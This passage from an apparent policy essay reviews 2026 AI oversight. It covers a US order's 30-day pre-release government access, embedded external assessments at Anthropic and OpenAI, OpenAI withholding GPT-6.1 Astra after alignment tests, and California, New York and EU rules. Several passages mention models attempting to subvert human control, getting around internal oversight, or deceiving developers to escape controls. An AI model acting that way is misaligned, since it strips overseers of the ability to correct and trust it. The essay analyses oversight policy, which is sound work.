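Companies can still slow down on their own. After the incidents of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some training to improve safety (Cotra 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). A common minimum waiting period would reduce the competitive disadvantage of slowing down, though a developer outside the arrangement would benefit while the others waited.

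### Thirty days for the government

The federal government came close to creating a common waiting period in June 2026. An early draft of an executive order would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before release to other trusted partners, and some industry officials pushed for 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. On 2 June, President Trump signed a version with a 30-day limit.

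*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified test of the model's cyber capabilities. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer helps the government choose.

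Press coverage tended to simplify the timing. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, described a 30-day period before companies release their models more widely. Under the order, that period comes before trusted partners get the model, so the public may wait longer. Thirty days is also the maximum, and a developer could offer three and still take part. The order states that it doesn't authorise any mandatory licence or clearance for new models.

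The order's test covers very little as a form of impact review. It concerns one kind of danger. Officials share the results with developers "as appropriate", and developers do not have to respond. A research model that a company never plans to release has no release date to count the 30 days from, so the order would not have required anyone to examine the model behind the Hugging Face break-in.

It is hard to tell how much developers have used the arrangement. In August, Tucker's *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (2026) reported that many details remained confidential. The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), advised developers to consider whether their release timelines should allow for the 30 days. Planning for the 30 days may prove to be the order's most useful effect, because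 a month is much easier to accommodate when it is already in the schedule than when someone tries to add it at the end.

### What outside assessors can see and publish

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had started giving a METR team access like an employee's. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms differ considerably.

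| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks, with staff whom OpenAI approves |
| Access | Company laptops, offices and internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk teams have | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, and selected tests and transcripts |
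| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, with limits on what employees say | Transluce controls the text but can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
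| Right to describe the effect of redactions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

METR also has an agreement with OpenAI to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards for its results. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access. The fourth assessor, Goodfire, studies the internal workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz says this seems a lot like contract work.

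He also argues that OpenAI has fallen short of the promise its chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access. The assessors' descriptions of their access support his argument. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "scoped rules of access". OpenAI and Transluce intend to arrange a fuller assessment in early 2027.

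The limit on internal-only models is the most damaging restriction in the table. Transluce may find its most important evidence in a model that only staff use, and it would have to leave that evidence out. Similarly, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo might therefore never publish a warning like the one that two OpenAI employees sent to executives before the break-in, although it could say that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

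Anthropic's written terms look better, but its first large disclosure was less open than they suggest. The company had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), although in October it had described only narrow categories for redaction. It removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, say that the redactions mattered and list much of what was missing.

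Readers must therefore trust METR on the central findings. When the chair of the House of Commons business committee asked about the redactions, White replied on 4 December that Anthropic would not provide the full report because the information could help other AI developers. She accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

Companies could fix much of this by giving the full report to someone who can act on it. Transluce will send its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can raise disputes with the committee. A public body that could keep the report confidential would be better still, because the committee oversees the company it would have to criticise.

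Money can weaken independence too. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. Anthropic also works with the consulting firm Accenture, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for this kind of evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). A firm investing that much alongside Anthropic has more to lose from a harsh finding than a nonprofit that accepts no fee. Anthropic acknowledges in the announcement that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluators and no standard for their access.

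Cotra raises the deeper objection that talk of "auditing" is premature, because companies seldom make structured safety claims that anyone could check and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Apollo's pilot partly addresses the first problem. It will examine four specific claims, including that training did not reward subversion and that models have not attempted it during internal use. The second problem remains, because an assessor may search carefully for attempted subversion, find none and still not know how much the search would have missed.

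None of these published agreements lets an assessor delay a training run or a release. Apollo warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such work may achieve little if its findings have little influence on decisions. Requiring the company to answer each serious finding in writing before it goes ahead would be a modest improvement.

### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, shortly before its planned October release, though no outsider forced it to. Reuters reported that the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend.

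This is evidence that a test can affect a decision. Staff ran tests that a commercially valuable model could fail, the results reached people with authority, and those people accepted a delay. Outsiders can't distinguish a good review from one that never stops anything by reading the documents, so they learn more from a single refusal than from several published frameworks.

OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra tells outsiders little about how its review works. An agency's file would contain an independent reviewer's comments and the name of whoever declined to accept the risk. The public has no comparable record for GPT-6.1 Astra, so outsiders can't tell whether a rule required the decision or executives chose it. One refusal also doesn't show how many faulty models pass the tests. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, which could have resulted from a better model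 or a more lenient judgement.

The decision was also about release. By the time a company runs its final alignment tests, its employees may have been working with the model for weeks. Withholding the model from customers protects them, but the company still has to decide whether the model should keep its access to internal systems.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Later amendments brought it close to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act sets binding duties for the most capable general-purpose models, and companies can sign a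 code of practice to show how they comply.

| | California | New York | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Publish a report that summarises assessments of catastrophic risk | Much as in California | Assess systemic risks and send the EU's AI Office a report on the model |
| Internal use | Cover it in the company's framework and send summaries to the state, normally every three months | Much as in California | Assess risks throughout the model's life, including development |
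| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Staff who raise concerns | Protection from retaliation, and an anonymous internal channel | No protection specific to AI staff | No retaliation for informing the authorities |

California requires a large developer's published framework to cover the risk that a model used internally will get around the company's own oversight. The developer must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use. These rules cover use before release, which a review tied to a release date misses, although the public doesn't see the summaries.

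California's incident rule is narrower, and several of its categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. A break-in that hurt nobody would count only if the model had deceived its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute whether the Hugging Face case qualifies. The European code names cyberattacks among the incidents that companies must report within five days, which is a much clearer instruction for on-call staff.

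California's protection for staff comes close to giving them a right to an answer, which federal reviewers lack. When an employee reports a concern through the anonymous channel, a large developer must tell them every month what it is doing about it, and must inform its officers and directors at least quarterly. However, the law covers only employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer with other duties who finds a problem may have to rely on other laws.

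Penalties in California reach $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that the main duties cover. The state can punish a developer for ignoring its own framework, but can't use California's Act to block a release. New York's legislature passed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed it. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model once it is on the European market. By then, the developer's own staff may have been using it for months.
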